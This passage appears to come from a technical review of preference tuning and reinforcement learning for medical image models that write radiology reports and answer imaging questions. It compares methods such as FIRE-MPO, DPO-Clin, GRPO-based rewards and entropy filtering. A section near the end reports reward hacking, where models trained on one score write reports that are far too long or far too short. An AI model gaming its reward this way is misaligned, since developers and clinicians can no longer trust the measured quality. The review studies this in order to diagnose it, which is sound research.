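The two directions of the KL divergence penalize different changes. Suppose the reference model gives "left" and "right" a probability of 0.5 each, and training raises "left" to 0.99. The forward penalty, *D*<sub>KL</sub>(π<sub>ref</sub> ‖ π<sub>θ</sub>), is 1.61, and the reverse penalty is 0.64. The forward penalty is larger because "right" was likely under the reference model and now has a probability of only 0.01, even though that change may be correct. If training instead raises a word from 0.001 to 0.2, the forward penalty is 0.22 and the reverse penalty is 0.88. The reverse penalty therefore does more to limit increases in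 the probability of words that were very unlikely under the reference model. FIRE-MPO gives the two penalties equal weight.

### How much it gains

The table compares FIRE-MPO with four other methods. Two of them, RRPO and Mask-DPO, also restrict the reward to the parts of a response that differ, but they come from outside medicine. Two of FIRE-MPO's authors developed RRPO. The average covers SLAKE, VQA-RAD and the GREEN score for IU-Xray reports. Recall falls when a report leaves out findings.

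| Training | HuatuoGPT-Vision, average | HuatuoGPT-Vision, GREEN | HuatuoGPT-Vision, recall | Qwen3-VL, average | Qwen3-VL, GREEN | Qwen3-VL, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2 | 71.6 | 58.5 | 63.2 | 72.2 | 71.2 |
| DPO | 64.5 | 71.7 | 59.3 | 62.7 | 71.1 | 71.2 |
| MMedPO | 66.4 | 74.5 | 68.5 | 64.9 | 73.0 | 72.4 |
| RRPO | 68.2 | 78.8 | 64.2 | 65.3 | 73.3 | 72.4 |
| Mask-DPO | 61.5 | 58.4 | 55.6 | 66.1 | 75.1 | 76.3 |
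| FIRE-MPO | 69.7 | 80.7 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 76.2 | 73.9 |

FIRE-MPO's average is about five points above DPO's on both models, but less than two points above the best of the other methods. It also doesn't have the best recall on either model. With HuatuoGPT-Vision, MMedPO's recall is almost five points higher, which matters because omissions are hard to notice in a draft.

FIRE-MPO's gain over DPO comes from both its preference pairs and its loss. On SLAKE, DPO with pairs in the references' style scored 62.0. Switching only the pairs to FIRE-MPO's raised the score to 64.3, and switching only the loss raised it to 63.8. Switching both raised it to 68.1.

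The team's other ablations, which remove or replace one part of the method at a time, used HuatuoGPT-Vision. Without a KL penalty, the GREEN score dropped from 80.7 to 58.4. The team attributes the drop mainly to the missing forward penalty, but the model scored 81.0 with the reverse penalty alone, which contradicts this explanation. Either penalty alone was enough to prevent the drop. Qwen3-VL may not need a KL penalty, since Mask-DPO doesn't have one and still got the second-best GREEN score on that model.

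The noisy images contributed very little. Without them, the average was 69.3 instead of 69.7, and the GREEN score was slightly higher. Poorly chosen images were worse than leaving out the image comparison. The average fell to 68.4 when the team replaced noise on the lesion with noise over the whole image, to 61.7 with cropped images, and to 60.7 with black ones.

Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues also measured the models' attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the image contributes at a given step. In the deeper layers, FIRE-MPO kept more attention on the region the question was about, whereas DPO left the pattern almost unchanged. This is encouraging, but a model can attend to the right region and still misinterpret it.

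### Does reversing the preference teach caution?

The reversed preference is meant to stop the model from giving a definite answer when the evidence is hidden. But the loss favors a wrong answer that is just as definite.

Suppose the margin with the original image is 0.5. If the model is indifferent between the two answers given the noisy image, the first two terms of the loss add up to 0.543. If it prefers the wrong answer by a margin of 0.5, they add up to 0.521. The loss therefore rewards choosing the wrong answer over being undecided.

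Reversing the preference is defensible when the noise hides a lesion and the wrong answer is "No lesion", but not when the correct answer is "No". In one of the team's published examples, the question is whether a patient has a pneumothorax, and the patient doesn't. The method covers the lungs with noise, and reversing the preference then favors an answer that reports a pneumothorax, which trains the model to make commission errors on unclear images.

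Questions about the type of scan have a similar problem. No single region contains the answer, so the method adds faint noise to the whole image and reverses the preference. If the image is an MRI, the model learns to favor a wrong answer such as "CT", even though the noise is probably too weak to hide the scan type.

The low weight of the reversed preference limits the harm, and the benchmark scores didn't suffer overall. But the team didn't test whether the model abstains when an image is unclear. A safer target would be a refusal to answer, like the ones Ahmed and colleagues used for blank images.

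### Building pairs around known errors

Kim and colleagues found that standard DPO left many visual errors, so they built new preference pairs around the four types of error their reviewers had counted. They listed keywords for each, such as "CT" and "MRI" for the type of image or "left" and "right" for the side, and used them to find suitable training examples. GPT-4o then replaced the keyword in the correct answer with a plausible wrong one and left the rest unchanged.

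They also built pairs of images. For a chest CT with a finding on the right, the rejected image would be a similar CT with the finding on the left. This image is intact and differs in the relevant detail, so the model can't reject it just by detecting damage, as it could with a blurred or cropped copy.

The team trained LLaVA-Med on 10,000 such examples, using the text pairs, the image pairs or both. The table shows accuracy on VQA. The third column of numbers gives the highest score in each row among the nine earlier versions of DPO.

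| Questions | Before training | SFT | Best earlier DPO | Targeted text pairs | Targeted image pairs | Text and image pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 38.7% | 41.0% | 42.0% | 45.5% | 45.6% | 45.4% |
| Type of image | 49.8% | 56.2% | 63.6% | 69.4% | 69.0% | 69.1% |
| Side or position | 26.6% | 30.2% | 32.9% | 35.9% | 36.0% | 35.9% |
| Body part | 40.3% | 43.2% | 43.4% | 45.5% | 45.6% | 45.5% |
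| Precise location | 10.0% | 14.2% | 14.9% | 20.8% | 20.8% | 20.9% |

The improvement over SFT is larger than for any earlier version of DPO. It is clearest on questions about the type of image, which a hospital usually knows already. On the 522 questions about side and position, the model trained on targeted text pairs got about 30 more right than the SFT model, but it still got 64% wrong.

The team sorted the test questions with the same keyword lists they had used to build the training pairs. The last four rows therefore measure performance on terms the model had practiced, and they could omit questions that describe a position in other words. The score for all questions doesn't depend on the sorting, but the targeted terms are common there too. The body-part list alone matched 6,233 of the 8,231 questions.

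The three targeted versions also scored almost the same in every row, which is odd because the text pairs train the model to reject a wrong answer, while the image pairs contain no wrong answers. If the contrasts were responsible for the gains, we might expect different contrasts to help with different questions, or the combination to do better than either alone. The simplest explanation is that much of the gain came from the correct answers selected for these keywords, which all three versions share. SFT on those examples would test this, but Kim and colleagues don't report such a run. Their expert review also covered only the earlier models, so we don't know whether targeted pairs reduce severe errors in captions or reports.

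### Finding an image that fits the wrong report

DPO-Clin, a method for chest X-ray and endoscopy reports, avoids the main problem with FIRE-MPO's reversed preference. Like FIRE-MPO, it reverses the preference when the image changes, but it uses a real image for which the "wrong" report is correct (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation*).

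Suppose a model reports an effusion in a patient who doesn't have one. Software first compares the findings in the draft with those in the radiologist's report and lists what the model invented, missed or contradicted. GPT-4o uses this list to correct the draft while keeping its wording. The team then searches the training set for a patient whose report agrees with the original draft, and picks the X-ray that looks most like the first patient's. With *m*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>1</sub> for the first patient's image and corrected report, and *m*<sub>2</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub> for the retrieved image and the original draft, the loss is

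$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(m_1;\, y_1 \text{ over } y_2) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(m_2;\, y_2 \text{ over } y_1)$$

A model that ignores the images has the same margin, Δ, for both patients. Its loss is −log σ(Δ) − log σ(−Δ), which is never lower than 1.386, the value at the start of training. The model can lower this loss only by responding to the difference between the images. FIRE-MPO's reversed preference has too little weight to guarantee that a model must use the images to improve. If a model can tell which answer is correct from the wording alone, it can lower the first two terms of FIRE-MPO's loss from 0.762 to 0.335 without using the image.

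Hu and colleagues tested DPO-Clin on two report generators already trained with SFT. The table gives F1 scores for the 14 CheXbert labels, averaged so that rare findings count as much as common ones. For endoscopy, F1 measures only whether the report is normal or abnormal.

| Model and test | SFT only | MMedPO | DPO-Clin |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2GenGPT, MIMIC-CXR | 0.389 | 0.420 | 0.437 |
| R2GenGPT, IU-Xray | 0.303 | 0.332 | 0.350 |
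| RADAR, MIMIC-CXR | 0.460 | 0.478 | 0.490 |
| RADAR, IU-Xray | 0.325 | 0.345 | 0.362 |
| R2GenGPT, endoscopy | 0.798 | 0.834 | 0.852 |

The gains over MMedPO are small but consistent, and they hold on IU-Xray, which the team used only for testing. With the same text pairs but no retrieved images, R2GenGPT scored 0.420 on MIMIC-CXR. The text pairs therefore account for about two-thirds of the gain over SFT, and the images for the rest.

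Editing the drafts without the list of errors can undo the benefit. When GPT-4o corrected RADAR's drafts this way, a CheXbert F1 score that gives common findings more weight fell from 0.627 to 0.615, below the score of the model without preference tuning. With the list, it rose to 0.645. Using the radiologists' original reports as the chosen responses slightly raised BLEU but lowered the clinical scores, which supports stylistic reward hacking as the explanation.

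DPO-Clin is also meant to reduce the model's uncertainty about findings it already gets right. When uncertainty about a correct term is high, the method replaces it with the model's second most likely term and uses the altered report as the rejected one. After training, average uncertainty for correct findings fell from 0.514 to 0.282. The team measured this only for correct findings. If uncertainty also fell for incorrect findings, doctors would have a harder time spotting the errors.

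Like most methods of this kind, DPO-Clin treats the radiologist's report as complete, so it also teaches the model to omit whatever the radiologist left out.

### Scoring each step of the reasoning

*ClinCoT* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies preferences to intermediate reasoning as well as the final answer. A tool proposes regions of the image that might show particular diseases. The model writes a reasoning step for each region, and two medical language models score each step. The best step stays in the chain before the model moves on to the next, for three steps in total. A step's score also depends on the quality of the next step, so the method favors regions that lead to better reasoning later.

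The loss uses the difference between the two scores to set how far apart the chosen and rejected reasoning should be. The team also generates new pairs with the updated model in each of four training rounds, so the pairs reflect its current mistakes.

With LLaVA-Med after SFT, ClinCoT scored 75.8% on closed SLAKE questions, compared with 75.2% for MMedPO. On closed VQA-RAD questions, its lead was 0.25 points, about one question at most. Without SFT, ClinCoT trailed MMedPO on VQA-RAD. The largest gain was on IU-Xray reports, where ROUGE-L rose from 30.1 to 31.7, but ROUGE-L measures only word overlap with the reference reports.

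Even these small leads are uncertain. The scores for MMedPO and the other baselines match those that Zhu and colleagues published for MMedPO, so Liu and colleagues probably reused them instead of rerunning every method under the same conditions. Another weakness is that the scoring formula uses only the text of the reasoning, so the two judges can assess whether a step is medically plausible but not whether the image supports it.

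### Repairing what the model sees

All of these methods change how a model generates text. Chang, Wang and Ma (2025) argue in *Enhancing Medical Large Vision-Language Models via Alignment Distillation* that the errors start earlier, in how the model represents the image. They plotted LLaVA-Med's internal vectors for 100 abdominal CT scans and found that the vectors for liver cancer were mixed with those for healthy liver and nearby organs. UniMed-CLIP, an encoder trained on medical images and text, separated these groups better.

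Replacing LLaVA-Med's encoder with UniMed-CLIP would require expensive retraining, because the rest of the model expects the old encoder's vectors. The team's method, MedAlign, uses distillation instead, which means training one model to imitate another. During SFT, it adds a loss that compares how similar each pair of image patches is in the two models:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{vis}} = \underset{i,\,j}{\text{average}} \; \big(S^{\text{expert}}_{ij} - S^{\text{model}}_{ij}\big)^2$$

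Here *S<sub>ij</sub>* is the cosine similarity between patches *i* and *j*, and the average covers every pair of patches. If a tumor patch and a healthy patch have a similarity of 0.3 in UniMed-CLIP and 0.9 in LLaVA-Med, the squared difference for that pair is 0.36, and training lowers their similarity in LLaVA-Med. A second loss trains the model's attention to resemble UniMed-CLIP's. UniMed-CLIP computes its attention from the image alone, so the target is the same whether the question is about the liver or the spleen.

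The gains over plain SFT were modest. On MIMIC-CXR reports, CheXbert scores rose from 27.6 to 29.5 for HuatuoGPT-Vision and from 25.0 to 25.7 for LLaVA-Med. On open VQA-RAD questions, LLaVA-Med improved from 37.0 to 39.6, while HuatuoGPT-Vision's score stayed at 43.8.

Gurram's experiments on erased lesions support the view that perception often limits these models, but MedAlign only partly addresses this problem. Because it keeps the original encoder and uses UniMed-CLIP only during training, MedAlign can help the model organize the visual information the encoder captures but cannot recover information the encoder loses.

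Chang and colleagues compared MedAlign with seven ways of changing how a model generates text, but not with preference tuning. Their SFT baseline is still useful, and the table lists it alongside the ClinCoT paper's results for the same model, LLaVA-Med 1.5, on closed questions.

| Training | SLAKE | VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, ClinCoT paper | 65.6% | 64.3% |
| SFT, then MMedPO, ClinCoT paper | 75.2% | 67.6% |
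| SFT, then ClinCoT, ClinCoT paper | 75.8% | 67.9% |
| SFT, MedAlign paper | 88.5% | 74.4% |
| SFT with MedAlign, MedAlign paper | 89.0% | 74.8% |

The same pattern appears with HuatuoGPT-Vision, which reached 90.1% on closed SLAKE questions with SFT alone, compared with 81.3% for FIRE-MPO. The papers may have used different amounts of training and scored answers differently, so these aren't controlled comparisons. But the gaps between the SFT results are much larger than the gains from any of the new methods, which suggests that some of those methods improve on weak baselines.

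A high SLAKE score after SFT doesn't prove better vision either, because models can learn which answers are common in a dataset. The text-only model that beat radiologists on ReXVQA did this. To test whether precise preferences correct visual errors, researchers would need to train a strong SFT model on them and evaluate it on swapped or edited images, where knowing the usual answers doesn't help.

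## What does reinforcement learning with clinical rewards add?

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from a score for each new draft it writes, so it needs no preference pairs. This usually raises clinical scores above those of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and in one large CT project the biggest gains were on scans from outside the training data. But most teams also test with the score they use as the reward, and a November 2026 experiment suggests that the training mainly changes what a model writes, not what it detects.

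### GRPO on one X-ray

The most common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several drafts for the same X-ray, and a reward function scores each one, usually by comparing it with the radiologist's report. A draft's advantage, *A<sub>i</sub>*, is the distance between its reward, *r<sub>i</sub>*, and the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

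Suppose an X-ray shows a small left pleural effusion and a nodule, and the model writes four drafts that receive the invented rewards below. The rewards have a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.22.

| Draft | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Misses both findings and invents a pneumothorax | 0.2 | −1.15 |
| Puts the effusion on the right and misses the nodule | 0.4 | −0.23 |
| Reports the effusion correctly, misses the nodule and invents edema | 0.4 | −0.23 |
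| Reports both findings correctly | 0.8 | +1.61 |

Training makes the last draft more likely and the other three less likely, by maximizing

$$\frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1 - \epsilon,\, 1 + \epsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here ρ<sub>i</sub> is the draft's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. In practice, the software calculates this ratio for each token. Clipping limits how much the model can change in response to one group of drafts. With ε = 0.2, raising a good draft's ratio above 1.2 brings no further gain. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model.

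In *CheXalign*, Hein and colleagues also had a model write four drafts per X-ray, but they did this only once, before training, and kept only the best and worst drafts. GRPO uses all the drafts and collects new ones as the model changes, so it keeps correcting errors the model still makes. This takes much more computing. In *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning*, Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra (2026) needed 35 hours for GRPO and 3 hours for SFT on the same number of processors.

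The example also shows some weaknesses of GRPO. Every word in a draft shares the same advantage, so the third draft's correct statement about the effusion becomes less likely along with its invented edema. If no draft mentions the nodule, GRPO can't reinforce mentioning it. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, tiny differences can count as much as large ones. With rewards of 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.41, the last draft has an advantage of +1.73, higher than that of the clearly better draft in the table.

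### Scoring the whole report

The simplest clinical reward is a single score for the report. In *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used the CheXbert F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's findings that match the radiologist's report) and recall (the share of the radiologist's findings that the model includes). Late in training, they added a small BLEU reward to improve the wording. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small general-purpose model, and tested it on MIMIC-CXR.

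| Training | Data used for reinforcement learning | Precision | Recall | CheXbert F1 | GREEN | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | – | 0.441 | 0.386 | 0.385 | – | – |
| GRPO | 100% | 0.503 | 0.576 | 0.507 | 0.261 | 0.246 |
| DiTPO | 100% | 0.519 | 0.576 | 0.516 | 0.311 | 0.289 |
| GRPO | 20% | 0.520 | 0.549 | 0.502 | 0.278 | 0.262 |
| DiTPO, selected X-rays | 20% | 0.493 | 0.614 | 0.516 | 0.258 | 0.231 |

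GRPO raised the CheXbert score by 0.122, mostly through better recall, but this probably overstates what reinforcement learning added. SFT updated only the vision encoder and the connector, while reinforcement learning updated the whole model, which could explain part of the gain. An earlier system, SS-ACL, had already reached 0.505 with SFT alone.

CheXbert was both the reward and the main test. On GREEN, which was not used as a reward, plain GRPO scored 0.261. Three older SFT systems scored higher on GREEN, between 0.264 and 0.282, although their CheXbert scores were lower than plain GRPO's. A model also can't learn from a CheXbert reward which side an effusion is on.

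DiTPO, the team's own method, addresses the problem of shared credit by multiplying each word's advantage by a weight that grows with the word's influence on CheXbert's labels. This added only 0.009 to the CheXbert score but 0.050 to GREEN. The higher weights seem to fall on important words. Hiding the 10% of words with the highest weights changed the diagnosis labels 32.7% of the time, compared with 16.4% for random words.

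In 35.5% of the groups, every draft received the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them. The team therefore had the SFT model write ten drafts for each X-ray and favored X-rays where the drafts disagreed about the diagnosis. This reduced the share of such groups to 16.9%, and DiTPO reached the same CheXbert score, which served as the reward, with a fifth of the data. But two scores that were not used as the reward fell, GREEN from 0.311 to 0.258 and RadGraph F1 from 0.289 to 0.231.

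### Scoring sentences, regions and reasoning

Other rewards compare smaller parts of the text. In *SDR*, software converts each sentence of the draft and of the radiologist's report into a vector, then measures the distance from each sentence to its closest match in the other report, regardless of sentence order. The Chamfer version averages these distances within each report and then averages the two results, while the Hausdorff version uses only the largest distance. Suppose a draft matches both of the radiologist's sentences perfectly but adds a third sentence describing an invented fracture, at a distance of 0.3 from its closest match. The Chamfer distance is ½ × (0.3/3 + 0) = 0.05 and the Hausdorff distance is 0.3, so the Hausdorff reward penalizes a single invention much more.

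Averaged over three small models, the Hausdorff reward raised the CheXbert score on MIMIC-CXR from 0.495 after SFT to 0.515, while a reward that required an exact match lowered it to 0.473. The Hausdorff gain is modest, but it is better evidence than usual because CheXbert wasn't the reward. On a second dataset, however, the Chamfer reward raised one model's CheXbert score from 0.705 to 0.734 but lowered its RadGraph score from 0.247 to 0.224. The method also relies on a general-purpose sentence encoder, which probably gives "small left effusion" and "small right effusion" very similar vectors.

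Musinguzi and colleagues reward a model for looking in the right place. Before writing the report, their model lists regions of the chest, draws a box around each and describes what it finds there. The location reward is the overlap between the model's box and the correct one, divided by the total area the two boxes cover (IoU). The model gets the factual reward, a RadGraph score for its description, only if the overlap is large enough:

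$$R = R_{\text{location}} + \mathbf{1}[\text{IoU} > 0.25] \, R_{\text{factual}}$$

This is a lenient requirement. A box of the right size that is off by half its width still has an overlap of 0.33.

On MIMIC-CXR, the RadGraph score was 16.9 out of 100 after SFT, 20.4 after training on examples of this reasoning and 27.9 after GRPO. RadGraph was also part of the reward, so the last figure may be inflated. The team tried the rewards separately in shorter runs. With only the location reward, the model drew good boxes but repeated the same finding for different regions. It did worse on four of five measures with only the factual reward than with neither reward, and the team thinks the model learned to attach correct findings to the wrong regions. The factual-only result is uncertain because the paper gives identical scores for what should be a different experiment, with an overlap threshold of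 0.

Liang, An and colleagues (2025) argue in *CheXPO-v2* that rewarding only the final answer also encourages models to "overthink", producing long, convoluted reasoning that is hard to verify and can hide factual errors. Their method breaks the reasoning into triplets of a disease, a relation and a body part, such as "effusion, located in, left pleural space". The reward depends on how consistent these triplets are with a knowledge graph, so a wrong disease or location lowers the reward even when the final answer is right. They report that the method clearly outperformed GRPO on MIMIC-CXR-VQA, a set of questions about chest X-rays. Correct triplets make the reasoning easier to check, but they don't prove that the model used that reasoning to reach the answer.

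### The trade between invented and missed findings

A model can reduce hallucinations by reporting fewer findings. Suppose an X-ray shows four abnormalities. A draft that lists only the most obvious one has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25. A draft that lists all four, plus two that aren't there, has a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 1.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation*, make this choice explicit with the reward

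$$R = \lambda \times \text{precision} + (1 - \lambda) \times \text{recall}$$

With λ = 0.9, the cautious draft scores 0.93 and the fuller draft 0.70. With λ = 0.3, the cautious draft scores 0.48 and the fuller draft 0.90. The team varied λ during training and gave its value to the model as an input. As intended, raising λ increased precision and lowered recall. A hospital could therefore change the balance between them without retraining the model, and might choose high recall for screening and high precision for confirming a diagnosis.

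The team also separately tested two parts of the method, the clinical reward and GRPO's comparison of drafts within a group. The table converts the published precision and recall on MIMIC-CXR, at λ = 0.3, into numbers of findings. "Unsupported" findings are those the radiologist's report didn't mention, so some may be real.

| Training | Found, per 100 in the radiologists' reports | Missed | Unsupported |
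|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 34 | 67 | 52 |
| Clinical reward only | 33 | 67 | 23 |
| Group comparison only | 40 | 60 | 33 |
| Both | 66 | 34 | 64 |

The clinical reward alone more than halved the number of unsupported findings but did not increase the number of real abnormalities found. With both parts, the model found twice as many real abnormalities but also made more unsupported claims than at the start. It had the best F1 score of the four, 0.571, but would rank last on a hallucination benchmark. Missing a pneumothorax is usually worse than raising a false alarm, but a radiologist who has to delete 64 unsupported findings for every 66 correct ones may stop reading the drafts carefully.

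The clinical reward alone improved only precision, which is odd because λ = 0.3 gives recall more than twice the weight of precision. The reward formula is evidently a poor predictor of a model's precision and recall, so developers need to measure both after training.

### A reward that uses the image

The rewards described so far compare a draft with annotations or with a radiologist's report. *Visual Alignment of Medical Vision-Language Models for Grounded Radiology Report Generation* (VALOR; Bose, Rajendran and colleagues, 2025) adds one that compares the draft with the X-ray. VALOR trains the model in two stages, both with a version of GRPO. In the first stage, the reward measures similarity to the radiologist's wording, with CheXbert and RadGraph scores added every few steps. In the second, a separate, frozen model scores how well each draft fits the image, and each draft's rank on that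 score determines its visual reward. Four drafts receive 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, even if their scores are almost equal. This reward makes up half of the total.

The table shows results for LLaVA-Med 1.5. F1 is out of 100 and covers the 14 standard chest X-ray labels.

| Training | IU-Xray, F1 | IU-Xray, GREEN | MIMIC-CXR, F1 | MIMIC-CXR, GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6 | 0.14 | 50.2 | 0.08 |
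| SFT | 38.8 | 0.11 | 49.8 | 0.10 |
| DPO | 40.5 | 0.12 | 50.4 | 0.11 |
| GRPO, wording reward only | 41.4 | 0.14 | 51.2 | 0.13 |
| MMedPO | 49.8 | 0.26 | 58.7 | 0.22 |
| VALOR, first stage | 55.8 | 0.32 | 61.9 | 0.26 |
| VALOR, both stages | 57.2 | 0.34 | 63.7 | 0.29 |

Plain GRPO beat plain DPO by less than one F1 point, so switching to reinforcement learning adds little by itself. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the clinical reward. The GREEN score more than doubled on IU-Xray even though it wasn't part of the reward, which suggests that the model did more than exploit CheXbert. The visual reward added less than two F1 points on each dataset.

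The absolute scores are still low, and the paper reports some of them inconsistently. It gives VALOR's ROUGE-L score on MIMIC-CXR as 10.85 in one table and 31.50 in another without explaining the difference. The visual reward is also limited by the accuracy of the frozen model it relies on. If that model misses a faint nodule, a draft that mentions the nodule gets no extra reward for it.

### Larger gains on outside CT scans

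The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning generalizes to new hospitals comes from CT. *Astra* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 90,678 chest and abdominal CT scans with reports from five sources. A language model first rewrote the reports in one format, keeping only the abnormal findings. After SFT, the team used GRPO with eight draft reports per scan.

Their reward, based on a measure called FORTE, checks four kinds of keyword in each region of the body: size or severity, location, appearance and diagnosis. It accepts synonyms, so the model isn't penalized for using a different word from the radiologist. A draft that repeats itself gets no reward. The table gives the average relative improvement over SFT.

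| Measure | Same sources as the training data | Outside datasets |
|---|---|---|
| RadBERT F1 (diagnoses) | 10.9% | 32.3% |
| RaTEScore (descriptions of findings) | 7.7% | 13.4% |
| FORTE (also the reward) | 24.7% | 45.1% |

FORTE improved most, as expected from the reward, but the other two measures also rose. All three improved more on the outside datasets. Wang and colleagues suggest that SFT mainly teaches a model to imitate how reports are written, whereas GRPO rewards getting the findings right. That would explain the larger gains on outside data, since writing habits differ between hospitals. Low starting scores, which are common on outside data, also make relative gains look larger.

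Many cases got worse despite the average gain. On one chest CT dataset, accuracy rose substantially in 39.6% of cases and fell in 21.9%. Astra also had higher precision than recall on this dataset, so it tended to miss findings rather than report false ones.

GRPO helped little on Atlas3.0, a dataset with machine-written reports that cover only the liver, pancreas and kidneys. The team thinks these reports varied too little for the reward to distinguish good drafts from bad ones. GRPO also didn't produce comparable gains with FORTE's original, shorter keyword list. A reward based only on RadBERT's disease labels gave worse overall results than the detailed one.

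Astra is also a rare case where radiologists graded the outcome. Six radiologists wrote reports with and without its drafts, and two senior radiologists scored the reports without knowing which were which. The assisted reports were more complete and accurate. But no group used drafts from the SFT version, so the study can't show whether reinforcement learning made the drafts more useful. Chen and colleagues leave a reader study of their adjustable model to future work.

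### Reward hacking and collapse

When Hein and colleagues used GREEN with DPO, their model wrote reports that were far too long. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues, 2025), reinforcement learning with a RadGraph reward instead led to very short reports and improved only the RadGraph score. Rewards based on BERTScore, GLEU (a relative of BLEU) and RadCliQ (which combines several measures) improved every measure tested. A single clinical score can therefore be a worse reward than a less clinical one if it is easier to exploit.

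VALOR's training collapsed when Bose and colleagues gave the clinical reward at every step instead of every few steps, which pushed the model towards short, overly cautious phrases. Training also failed when the visual reward was the only one in the second stage.

*REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, 2026) attributes some collapses to the penalty for moving away from the reference model. As the model improves, it moves further from this fixed copy, and the penalty can grow until it outweighs the reward. The method periodically resets both models to the version that has done best on validation data, which brings the penalty back to zero. When the reference model is uncertain while scoring a draft, the method also weakens the penalty if the draft is above average and strengthens it if the draft is below average.

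Their reward is BLEU-4, which they chose because it is stable and tends to rise with clinical scores. On MIMIC-CXR, the method reached an F1 score of 0.506 on the standard labels, close to what Lu and colleagues achieved by rewarding such labels directly. But it seems to transfer poorly. In a later comparison on IU-Xray, it scored 43.4 out of 100, while RGRG, a 2023 system trained without reinforcement learning, scored 60.2. Neither system had been trained for report writing on that dataset.

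### Does the model see any better?

Zuo, Lu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Beyond Language Optimization* and also tested whether GRPO improves a model's vision. They trained Qwen3-VL on MIMIC-CXR with SFT and then GRPO. In 100 sampled cases with 178 findings, GRPO corrected 44 errors and introduced 20 new ones, a net gain of 24.

They then swapped the vision encoders of the SFT and GRPO models, and neither model's CheXbert or RadGraph score changed much. If GRPO had taught the encoder to detect more, the SFT model should have improved with the GRPO encoder, and the GRPO model should have become worse with the SFT encoder. Freezing the encoder during GRPO also made almost no difference. For more than 70% of the 44 corrected findings, the part of the image that influenced the report was nearly the same before and after GRPO.

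The simplest explanation is that the encoder already captured these findings and GRPO taught the rest of the model to report them. Reporting them benefits patients, but a text-based reward gives the encoder little guidance about which parts of the image matter. The detailed experiment covers only one model and one type of image, so other models may behave differently.

Large gaps can remain after SFT and GRPO. The 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma still had an F1 score of 0 for consolidation, although 199 of the radiologists' reports in the test set mentioned it. If the model almost never wrote "consolidation" in its drafts, GRPO would have had almost nothing to reward.

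Zuo and colleagues trained a copy of the encoder on questions about specific regions in difficult X-rays. They inserted the copy's vectors for a region into the original model and kept those that made the correct answer more likely. A small added network then learned to reproduce these improvements. MedGemma's overall F1 score rose from 60.4 to 63.0, and its score for consolidation rose from 0 to 37.2. The overall score fell to 56.5 when they used every region where the copy was right and the original was wrong, without checking whether the vectors helped and without the added network. Even the best version missed about two-thirds of the consolidations.

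## Can unreliable outputs be caught before anyone acts on them?

Software can catch some unreliable outputs by asking the model the same question several times and withholding the answer if the responses disagree. In a radiology study, this removed about three-quarters of GPT-4o's wrong answers, but it left more than half of the questions unanswered and missed mistakes that the model made every time. A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right, and no published study seems to have measured whether preference tuning makes it better or worse.

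### Asking the same question many times

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so one question can produce several different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. Discrete semantic entropy measures the disagreement. Software asks the question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and computes

$$\text{DSE} = -\sum_i p_i \log_{10} p_i$$

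where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of answers in group *i*. The result is 0 if all the answers agree, and it rises as they spread over more groups. Above a chosen threshold, the software withholds the answer.

Suppose a model answers "What is the main abnormality?" ten times for each of two X-rays. For the first, it answers pleural effusion eight times, pneumonia once and a nodule once. For the second, the split is four, three and three.

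| Split | Calculation | Entropy | Threshold of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-1-1 | 0.8 × 0.097 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 | 0.28 | Answer shown |
| 4-3-3 | 0.4 × 0.398 + 0.3 × 0.523 + 0.3 × 0.523 | 0.47 | Answer withheld |

A looser threshold of 0.6 would let both answers through. The result also depends on how the software groups answers. If it treated "pleural effusion" and "fluid around the lung" as different answers, the first case would also look uncertain.

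*Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with 706 image-question pairs. Of these, 500 came from VQA-Med 2019, a public benchmark with equal numbers of questions about scan type, imaging plane, organ and abnormality. The other 206 used hospital images whose diagnoses four radiologists had agreed on. Each model answered every question 15 times at a high temperature, then grouped its own answers. The accuracy figures are for one further answer at a low temperature.

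| Model | Threshold | Accuracy on answered questions | Questions left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 51.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.6 | 65.9%* | 29.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 76.3% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 54.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6 | 60.4% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3 | 68.3%* | 29.3% |

\*The paper reports 62.9% for GPT-4o and 63.8% for GPT-4.1, but its results for the two datasets and its stated gains of 14.2 and 13.5 points imply 65.9% and 68.3%.

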